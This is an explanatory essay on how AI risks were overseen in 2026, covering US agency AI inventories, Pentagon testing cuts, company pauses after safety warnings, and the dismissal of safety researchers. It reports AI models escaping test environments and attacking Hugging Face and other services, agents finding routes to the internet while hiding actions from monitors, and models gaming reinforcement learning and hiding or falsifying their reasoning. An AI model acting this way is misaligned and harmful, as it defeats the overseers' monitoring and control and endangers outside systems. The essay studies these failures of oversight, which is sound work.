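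Some of these decisions are surely right. The two systems that the Department of Energy reclassified were Microsoft Copilot products, and an office assistant may not decide anything about anyone's rights. But Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that when a person also takes part in a decision, it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for it. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether AI was part of the process at all. That rule would cover more harmless systems, but it would give officials who wanted to avoid the checks less room to argue.

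### Changes at Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in late July, nearly four months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had retired four uses since January and deleted the entry for a customer service assistant. Three of the retired uses were high-impact. One was the "Hurricane Score", which the immigration enforcement agency had used since 2019 to estimate whether people awaiting a decision on their case might abscond. The other two were a résumé screening tool and a Coast Guard system for spotting people in the water.

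The same immigration agency moved a licence plate tracking tool back to pilot status, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. The agency gave no reason and removed the entries on safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress". A genuine pilot is exempt from the minimum checks, so a change of label could let a tool carry on much as before without them. The agency may instead have scaled the tool back, but the inventory does not show whether it did.

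Customs and Border Protection downgraded a traveller identity app without explanation and deleted its earlier entries on risk. But the department did explain why it had downgraded a visa database, and the reviews also led it to raise an airport screening tool to high-impact status.

These public records don't show whether a manager overruled a reviewer. An inventory can list an independent review as complete even if the reviewer asked for another month. A retired system may have failed a safety check, cost too much or been useless. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the Hurricane Score had not helped the agency as intended, but the department gave no reason. Evidence of overrides may well exist, since each impact assessment must contain the reviewer's comments and the signature of the official who accepted the risk. If agencies published those two items, outsiders could begin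 to count overrides.

### The cut to the Pentagon's testing office

Neither memorandum covers AI in national security systems. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation provides an important check on new weapons. Congress created it in 1983 to oversee tests under realistic conditions, and its director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. In December 2024, the Pentagon issued a manual on this kind of testing for weapons that use AI.

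In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. That is over $6 million for each of the 48 posts cut, so most of the savings would have to come from contractors and other spending.

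Hegseth had a reasonable point about duplication, because the military services have their own testers, but those testers belong to the service that is buying the weapon. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that the smaller office might not be able to oversee important programmes adequately.

Hegseth's order reduced the office's capacity rather than rejecting a particular test result, but the effect on safety can be similar. If an analyst who used to follow four weapons now has to follow eight, she may attend fewer trials and miss a fault without anyone overriding her. An inquiry into an override can look for the warning and the decision to ignore it, but neither exists if nobody had time to run the test.

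The staffing figures cannot show whether testing of AI weapons has become less thorough. That would require counts, from before and after the cut, of the AI systems the office examined and the faults it found that the services had missed.

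## Warnings and pauses at AI companies in 2026

AI companies mostly write their own rules about when to stop, and they can change them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that his company was the first to have a responsible scaling policy. The policy tied precautions to measured risk, so security and launch requirements became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic had also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

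### A promise that depends on competitors

Under the old pledge, weak safeguards were reason enough to stop. Now executives also have to consider how far the company is ahead of its competitors. Suppose a new model is very good at breaking into computers, and the company can't yet prevent thieves from stealing it. The company would pause if it had a six-month lead but could carry on if its lead were two weeks, although the danger is the same.

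The reason for such a condition is the risk of losing ground to a less careful competitor. Amodei (2026) made a broader version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He also called building AI too fast reckless.

Requiring a company to pause only if it has a significant lead works badly when several companies adopt the same condition. If three developers are within weeks of one another and all find the same danger, none has to pause. A lead is also hard to measure because companies keep their newest models secret. A safety team can test its own company's model but has to rely on executives' estimates of competitors' models.

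Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in a personal newsletter, recalls a similar objection to another Anthropic pledge, to slow down only if every rival did too. The writer had called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse.

A company with a loosely written promise may still hold back. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said that Anthropic had kept back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. This fits the new condition, because Anthropic believed it had a lead to give up. A harder test would come if a company found a serious danger while level with its rivals.

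### The emails about monitoring

Some months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees told senior executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, according to a New York Times report reprinted by DT Next. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

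The executives may have had a better reason than the schedule for not postponing the tests. The tests measured how capable the models were, so postponing them would also have delayed information that the safety staff needed. But a model that can act outside its test environment can do harm during the test, so the test needs its own safeguards.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and recognised that it needed to move faster. He did not directly address the two emails in the remarks the newspaper printed.

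OpenAI had already confirmed part of the employees' complaint in August, namely that its monitoring had gaps. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools such as a web browser. The employees may have meant a different gap.

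Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack. It would have had to cover the right test and detect what the models were doing, and somebody would have had to stop them in time. Google, Meta and Anthropic also disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations' systems, so the ignored emails cannot explain the whole problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who had criticised Microsoft's Bing tests, blamed bad security and sloppy training at OpenAI but said other companies were not much better.

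Acting on the warning would have required extra computing power as well as a few days' delay. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored activity, so a test that occupies 1,000 chips would need roughly 200 more. Teams at the company already compete for chips, and the two employees who identified the gap apparently had no budget to close it.

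OpenAI was also slow to welcome outside warnings. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI how they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, criticised them in a shared message channel, writing that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. Another group's bug report stalled until a member of the group contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly.

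The Times was suing OpenAI over copyright when it published these accounts, and the employees spoke anonymously. The messages its reporters saw are stronger evidence, but they can't show how many other warnings OpenAI received or how many of those it acted on.

### Who sees the whole risk

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team judged whether models could contribute to a catastrophe and designed ways to contain the danger. Its representative had defended the one-week test of GPT-4o in 2024. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, according to the newspaper's account as relayed by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Responsibility for biological and cyber risks was split, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI reportedly described the change as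 streamlining before a public share sale.

"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson replied. The company said its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin acknowledged in the article that OpenAI should have been asked for comment before publication. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

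In both accounts, specialists divide the work by subject. The accounts differ mainly on whether those specialists still form a team. For safety, it matters more whether someone sees all the findings together and can stop work because of them.

Suppose one specialist finds that a model can break into well-defended computers, but accepts the risk because it does so only on request. Another finds that the model sometimes goes beyond its instructions, but accepts that risk because so far it has only deleted a few files. Each judgement is reasonable by itself, but the two findings together mean that the model may break into computers without being asked.

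Jain should hear both findings if OpenAI's description is right, but the combined danger could go unnoticed if Constantin is right that no single team has all the information. Neither account makes clear whether Jain herself can stop a test or a launch, or can only advise the executives who can.

Elon Musk has claimed that safety is everyone's job at xAI, his AI company. The idea has some merit, because the engineers who build a model are often the first to see its faults. If they feel responsible for those faults, they may deal with them long before the late reviews that frustrated ethics staff at other companies. But each engineer may assume that a colleague has dealt with a problem, much as the product managers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed relied on specialist teams. Nobody has the task of combining the engineers' findings, either.

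The two OpenAI employees did what Musk's principle would require when they noticed a danger and told the people in charge, who overrode them. Making safety everyone's job would have helped only if it had also allowed the employees to stop the tests.

OpenAI's August rules are clearer about when to stop, at least in emergencies. If automated monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an urgent alert. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An unresolved doubt is therefore enough to justify a pause, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that Challenger was unsafe. But the procedure applies only after a monitor has flagged a model's behavior, so it would not have helped the testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off.

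### What the companies stopped

Reports of an AI company "pausing training" can refer to different stages. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, a model learns from a huge collection of data, and reinforcement learning comes later. Stopping either delays the next model, but existing models can still run inside the company and in its products. OpenAI therefore began its response to the July attack by restricting what its models could do in research.

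| Company and date | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet-connected tools | Until OpenAI had cleared each kind of work | A restricted way to run code, which returned fairly quickly |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale training and evaluations |
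| OpenAI, August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August, with no end date announced | Smaller-scale training and evaluations |
| OpenAI, August | Work on its Astra model that did not meet new security rules | Until staff had moved and upgraded it | Astra training and evaluations that met the rules |
| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Some advanced training, including riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Other training |
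| OpenAI, 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | Security tests using AI agents |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, into January | Smaller-scale research and product launches |

OpenAI said it took its August measures because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This explanation is better evidence of a connection between the attack and the measures than the order of events, though it is not proof. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), a source also said the attack had started a broader change in how AI companies thought about growing safely.

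OpenAI released Astra on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra even though it had reached the critical level, with much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The threshold determined how much protection the model needed, which gave the safety team a firm basis for demanding safeguards. But a team that thought no safeguard was good enough would still have had to persuade others not to release the model.

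Anthropic's summer pause also followed attacks by its own models, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). By then, each company knew that a leading competitor had recently stopped part of its training. That may have made pausing easier, though neither company has said so.

OpenAI's September pause is the clearest evidence that stopping to investigate was useful. It began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, and used such weaknesses to reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the faults before it resumed training. Its staff might have found some of them without a pause, but the models would have kept running in a faulty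 environment during the search.

In a statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That leaves open whether agents could have used a more difficult route.

OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were good enough. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published the findings of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They described several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they had not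 verified the repairs, whereas engineers in Gujarat went back to the factories and measured the pollution again.

### A delay that outsiders cannot see

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. He wrote that the company wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment, so that the model would behave as its developers intend. He added that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026).

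Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers were rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it. The actual loss was probably less than six weeks, since smaller-scale research continued and could make up some of the time.

The company also used the delay to move dozens of engineers from making models more capable to teams working on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The transfers may prove more important than the six-week pause because safety teams will still have the added staff when training resumes, though the executives who approved the transfers could also reverse them.

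Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. But on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to a new model. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even this sceptical writer believes that Anthropic postponed something.

In its prospectus, Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow it down compared with competitors. Amodei presented the same delay in his essay as evidence of a higher standard of safety. Both can be accurate. Investors wanted to know what the delay might cost them, while the essay's readers were more likely to ask whether Anthropic was being careful enough.

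The delay did not interrupt sales. Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, and its shares began trading ten days later. On the day of the essay the shares rose by about 7 per cent, though index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. The delay's cost will become clearer only when the next model comes out, but nobody will know how much an earlier start would have earned.

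### Why some warnings led to a pause

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

| | Emails about monitoring | OpenAI's August pauses | GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's pre-training delay |
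|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there already a public incident? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, but Amodei said none had prompted the delay |
| Was there a stated threshold? | None reported | Yes, for Astra's cyber capability | None reported | A higher standard, without a published measure |
| What did executives want? | To keep to the release schedule | To slow down until safeguards improved | To hold the model back | To delay and improve security |
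| What was the commercial cost? | Possible delays, and computing power for monitoring | "Great cost and delays" to research, by OpenAI's account | A postponed product | At least six weeks, partly offset by other research |

The most obvious difference is the public incident. Before July, the employees were warning about something that had not yet happened, and their executives could weigh a definite launch date against a possible accident. By late September, OpenAI had disclosed a serious attack and a further escape. If the executives had carried on and the next model had done the same, they could have been blamed.

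But several other things had changed by then. OpenAI had stricter rules, its models were more capable, and the new model may have behaved worse in tests. GPT-6 Astra had also been on the market for less than a month, so the company had a recent product to sell while it held back the next one. Any of these could have made the decision easier, and two cases from one company are too few to show which ones did. Anthropic's delay also shows that a company can slow down without citing a particular incident, though it decided this after a summer with many incidents.

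A stated threshold may help most with problems that people can describe in advance. The employees who emailed about monitoring had to persuade executives that their concern justified a delay. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who sent the same emails about such a model today would be reporting a broken rule, and the executives would have to explain why they were allowing it.

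Executives at both companies had publicly supported slowing down before the later pauses. In August, Altman told Time magazine that getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum. Forkast reproduced remarks from the same interview in which Mia Glaese, who led OpenAI's safety and alignment work, said, "We are very far from everything running back to normal." Such statements make it less risky for an employee to ask for a pause, because she can quote the chief executive to her manager. They also make a quiet override more embarrassing if it leaks.

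Executives may also gain from caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff gives executives a reason to listen to safety teams. However, he gives no figures, and he is chief executive of Anthropic, which benefits from a reputation for safety.

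### Staff who doubt that release can be safe

On 24 November, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. Her sources said the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

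The sources gave two technical reasons. More capable models get better at earning high scores in reinforcement learning in ways their developers did not intend, including by getting around safety restrictions. Researchers had also relied on reading the reasoning that models write before they act, but the newest models sometimes hid it or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

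The second problem weakens the usual argument for more testing. If the insurer's assistant gives bad advice, a tester with two more weeks can read more of its answers and find out how often. But if a model behaves well because it recognises a test, she may learn very little from two more weeks of good results. She would first need a better way to examine it, and nobody can say how long that will take to develop. Operational leaders therefore face a request for a pause with no clear end date, which is the kind they find hardest to grant.

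OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson denied that keeping a model internal makes it safe, told Mills that the company might hold back even at a cost, and mentioned the delay to pre-training. Both companies accepted that releases may have to wait, but neither responded to the employees who think training should stop.

Some employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought that their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the article names none of these employees and includes no response from executives to that allegation. Some of the sources were outside the companies, and the views of two dozen people don't show how many of their thousands of colleagues agree. After the article appeared,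 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly. If the employees testified under oath, lawmakers could ask them which models and tests they meant.

Amodei's essay came out six days after the article, but the prospectus shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least a month earlier. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei also announced a new rule in the essay that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research that would make future models more capable. He described the wait as a small first step towards preventing AI systems from building better versions of themselves without human guidance.

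During those two weeks, Anthropic can still use the model for work on alignment, security and safety. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which research counts as safety work, and the distinction is not always clear. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful for building its successor.

The two measures also place the burden of proof on different people. Anthropic has said it will extend the pre-training delay if security has not improved enough by January, so those who want to start training have to show that it has. The 14-day wait ends unless someone makes a case for extending it, so a safety team that finds something puzzling on the thirteenth day would have little time to make one, much like the insurer's tester on the Thursday before launch.

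On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The limits would change over time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China.

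Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that companies can make the risks very small by building AI carefully and more slowly. He and Lifland disagree largely about how long it will take to learn to control AI more capable than people. Delays of weeks or months could make a real difference if researchers are a year or two from a reliable method. Lifland believes they need many years, in which case a company would finish its six-week pause with most of the problem unsolved.

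## What happens to staff who object, 2024 to 2026

An employee whose managers have overruled her can leave, keep arguing or go along with the decision. The economist Albert Hirschman analysed such choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines how people respond when an organisation gets worse. Exit means leaving, and voice means complaining to someone who could put things right. Loyalty, or attachment to the organisation, makes people slower to leave and often readier to speak up, though some loyal members wait in silence for things to improve.

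Suppose the insurer's product manager launches the assistant against the tester's advice. If the tester resigns and talks to a newspaper, customers may learn that they should appeal. But when the manager proposes next month that the assistant also decide small claims, nobody at the meeting will have read the worrying conversations. Hirschman saw this as a general problem, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave.

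Staff who object but stay can also lose influence. Hirschman discussed American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but remained in government, where colleagues came to expect their objections and could discount them in advance. Critics carry more weight if they might leave and would be hard to replace. OpenAI's staff had this leverage in November 2023, when they threatened to resign together and Sam Altman got his job back.

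News of Jacob Coxon's exit from Anthropic in September 2026 reached a very wide audience. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, he warned that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. Altman and Dario Amodei endorsed slower development soon afterwards, although the attack on Hugging Face had already put them under pressure. Jan Leike's resignation and the departures from Google's Ethical AI team had also made internal disputes public. But everyone who left gave up their say in their employers' later decisions.

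### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was worth far more than a year's salary.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later criticised Microsoft's Bing tests, refused to sign. He risked nearly $2 million, according to AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in AI. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but the threat alone could deter former employees from speaking out. A former employee who saw a one in ten chance of losing $2 million for giving an interview would face an expected loss of $200,000.

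Such an agreement removes the main public benefit of a critic's departure. The critic is no longer in the company's meetings, and the public learns nothing from the departure.

OpenAI dropped the terms after the reports appeared and released most former employees from their promises. Altman later said the company had removed both the ban on criticism and the provisions for cancelling vested equity, according to CapEdge. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* reports that a spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, confirmed the removal of the ban on criticism. The senators also wanted OpenAI to remove any other terms that could penalise staff for raising concerns.

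In July 2024, whistleblowers said they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024). Without a ban on criticism, a former tester can say that a company rushed its safety tests, but a separate duty of confidentiality may still prevent her from publishing the results that would prove it.

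### A right to warn, and a narrower law

Kokotajlo's refusal helped bring together 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in June 2024. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop agreements that ban criticism over risks, create an anonymous way to report concerns, and support "a culture of open criticism" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

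The signatories' boldest request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. A company could object that an employee might be wrong about the danger and still reveal a valuable design. The signatories partly accepted this objection, agreeing that staff should use an adequate anonymous channel first, once one existed.

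California then gave some of these employees legal protection. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power.

| | "Right to Warn" request | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Current and former employees | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
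| Which concerns | Risks from the company's AI, whether or not a law forbids them | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act |
| Who may hear them | The board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation; the public if those channels fail | California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above the employee, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem |
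| Anonymous reporting | Yes | Yes, through an internal channel that large developers must provide |

The employee is protected even if she is mistaken, as long as she has reasonable cause for her belief. But under the Act's definition of a catastrophic risk, a single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one of several listed ways, such as a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight. The GPT-4o update that flattered distressed users would probably not qualify, because any harm was spread over many separate conversations. The rules would not protect the insurer's tester, because her employer does not train the models the Act covers.

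SB 53 also does not protect staff who report to journalists or independent safety organisations, nor does it cover every engineer who notices a danger. An older California law protects employees in general when they report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, but it is less useful for a danger that no law forbids.

Large developers must give an employee who uses the internal channel monthly updates on the investigation, and must report such concerns to their directors and officers at least every quarter. If a similar rule had applied to the Dutch tax authority, Sandra Palmen's memo could not have stayed with her managers. But developers don't have to pause anything while they investigate.

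An employee who sues over retaliation first has to show that her protected report probably contributed to her punishment. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons without the report. Much of the burden of proof therefore falls on the company, which holds most of the documents.

### More than a thousand signatures

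In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, staff at the leading AI companies used a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", to call for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI who had coined the term "pacing", described the letter as a request to the United States government.

Wang counted 1,386 signatories, including herself, in a post that Zvi reproduces in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. She guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of staff at the leading companies. OpenAI employees accounted for 394 signatures, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI fired them.

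Signing as a large group gives staff some protection. OpenAI could hardly dismiss 394 people for signing without badly damaging its research, and each signatory is less conspicuous than the two employees who emailed executives about monitoring. But the letter called for government action across the whole industry, not for OpenAI to stop a particular project by itself. An employer can tolerate that more easily than a demand to cancel an imminent launch.

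Altman publicly agreed with pacing on 12 September. After that, an OpenAI employee who wanted slower development could say that she agreed with her chief executive, which made the opinion safer to hold. Acting on it was not necessarily safer, because an employee who wanted outside evaluators to see more, or argued against a particular model design, could still be opposing a manager's decision.

OpenAI dismissed Wang 19 days after Altman's statement. The timing does not show that she lost her job for supporting the letter, and OpenAI gave another reason. But many others had signed the letter and Altman had agreed with it, and this did not protect her in a dispute about her own conduct.

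### The dismissals of 1 October

OpenAI dismissed Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak on the same day. Balesni and Korbak were lead authors on a 2025 paper about the value of reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. In the summer of 2026, some AI researchers were discussing designs in which models would write out less of this reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal in which he asked companies not to adopt these designs, and Balesni shared it with about two dozen OpenAI staff.

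Balesni and others at OpenAI then wrote a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt about it and removed company secrets before sending him a copy. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He had raised concerns within OpenAI that METR would not see enough, while Mia Glaese, who led OpenAI's safety work, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's own system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

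On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks, the company began looking for the source of the leak. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

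KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, and the researchers' letter give most of their side.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason given for dismissal, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikita Balesni | Tests of whether models follow their developers' intentions; industry limits on designs that are hard to monitor | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
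| Tomek Korbak | Monitoring models' reasoning; contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR, including through unapproved channels | He followed the policies as they stood while OpenAI was still writing new ones |
| Jasmine Wang | Safety cases | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, asked for its removal, and at once reported opening a sensitive message by mistake |

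All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also claimed to have found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express printed the statement in full. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman later said that Signal was unapproved but was not the sole reason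 for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem.

### Why the reason is hard to establish

OpenAI had good grounds to protect its model designs. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access much like that of its own employees, but told its employees not to discuss model architectures with METR. OpenAI also faced a serious threat from inside. On 13 October, the Justice Department announced charges against an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Former staff had complained for years that the company's secrets were too easy to reach, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* in The Indian Express. A company that responds to such warnings will probably become stricter about private messages to outsiders, including those from its safety staff.

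The leak also gives OpenAI a plausible reason for the investigation other than punishing critics. The leak concerned a design that made models harder to monitor, so investigators would naturally question people who worked on monitoring and talked to outsiders. Balesni and Korbak did both as part of their jobs, which also gave them reasons to criticise the design. Critics could therefore be over-represented among the suspects even if OpenAI wasn't targeting them.

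But a good reason to investigate doesn't prove the investigation's findings. OpenAI has not publicly accused the three of giving The Information its story, and Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to reporters. The company has not said what sensitive information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke. Employers often keep such details private for legal reasons, but without them there is no public evidence for the most serious accusation.

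Automatic deletion of messages is common among people who worry about hackers, and Korbak calls it a basic security practice, but it would also help somebody hide a leak. If the missing messages were deleted from both phones, the researchers can't use them to clear themselves, nor can OpenAI use them to prove its claim.

OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 was similar. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the company accused him of a leak, while he said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Zvi's *OpenAI #8* summarises his account, in which OpenAI told him it would not have dismissed him but for a memo he had also sent the board about poor security. His case makes the suspicion of a pretext more reasonable, but the evidence is largely his own account, and it cannot show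 what happened two years later.

An independent investigator would want to see the policies in force that summer, the record of what Balesni's managers had approved, and OpenAI's findings about each person. The investigator would also want to know how OpenAI treated employees who used Signal with outsiders but had not criticised the company. Retaliation would look more likely if OpenAI had only warned those employees, while dismissing them too would support its explanation.

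SB 53 might protect the three only in part. It does not list METR or Greenblatt as recipients, so a dismissal based only on conversations with them could fall outside its protection. Balesni's warnings to executives might be protected if they concerned a catastrophic risk as the Act defines it. OpenAI would then have to justify his dismissal only if a court first found that the warnings had contributed to it.

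### What colleagues may conclude

The dismissals could frighten other employees even if OpenAI's reasons were sound. Colleagues saw three prominent safety researchers lose their jobs on one day but could not see the evidence. If they don't know what is allowed, the safest course is to avoid anything that might not be. But their fear would not prove that OpenAI had punished anyone for speaking up.

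Suppose a METR evaluator asks an OpenAI engineer whether the monitors have been missing anything. The engineer gains little by answering frankly and may worry that some detail counts as sensitive. She can safely refer the question to her manager, but then the evaluator hears only what the manager chooses to say. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported that Wang raised this concern on X, writing that employees might be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on".

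Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand, and he is a party to the dispute. Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff or a count of concerns raised before and after 1 October. Such a count would be hard to interpret because OpenAI tightened its security and changed its testing rules during the same months.

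In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. Written rules would take OpenAI very little effort and would help whichever account of the dismissals is true. An engineer could show that she had followed the rules, and managers could more easily tell a leak from an authorised conversation.

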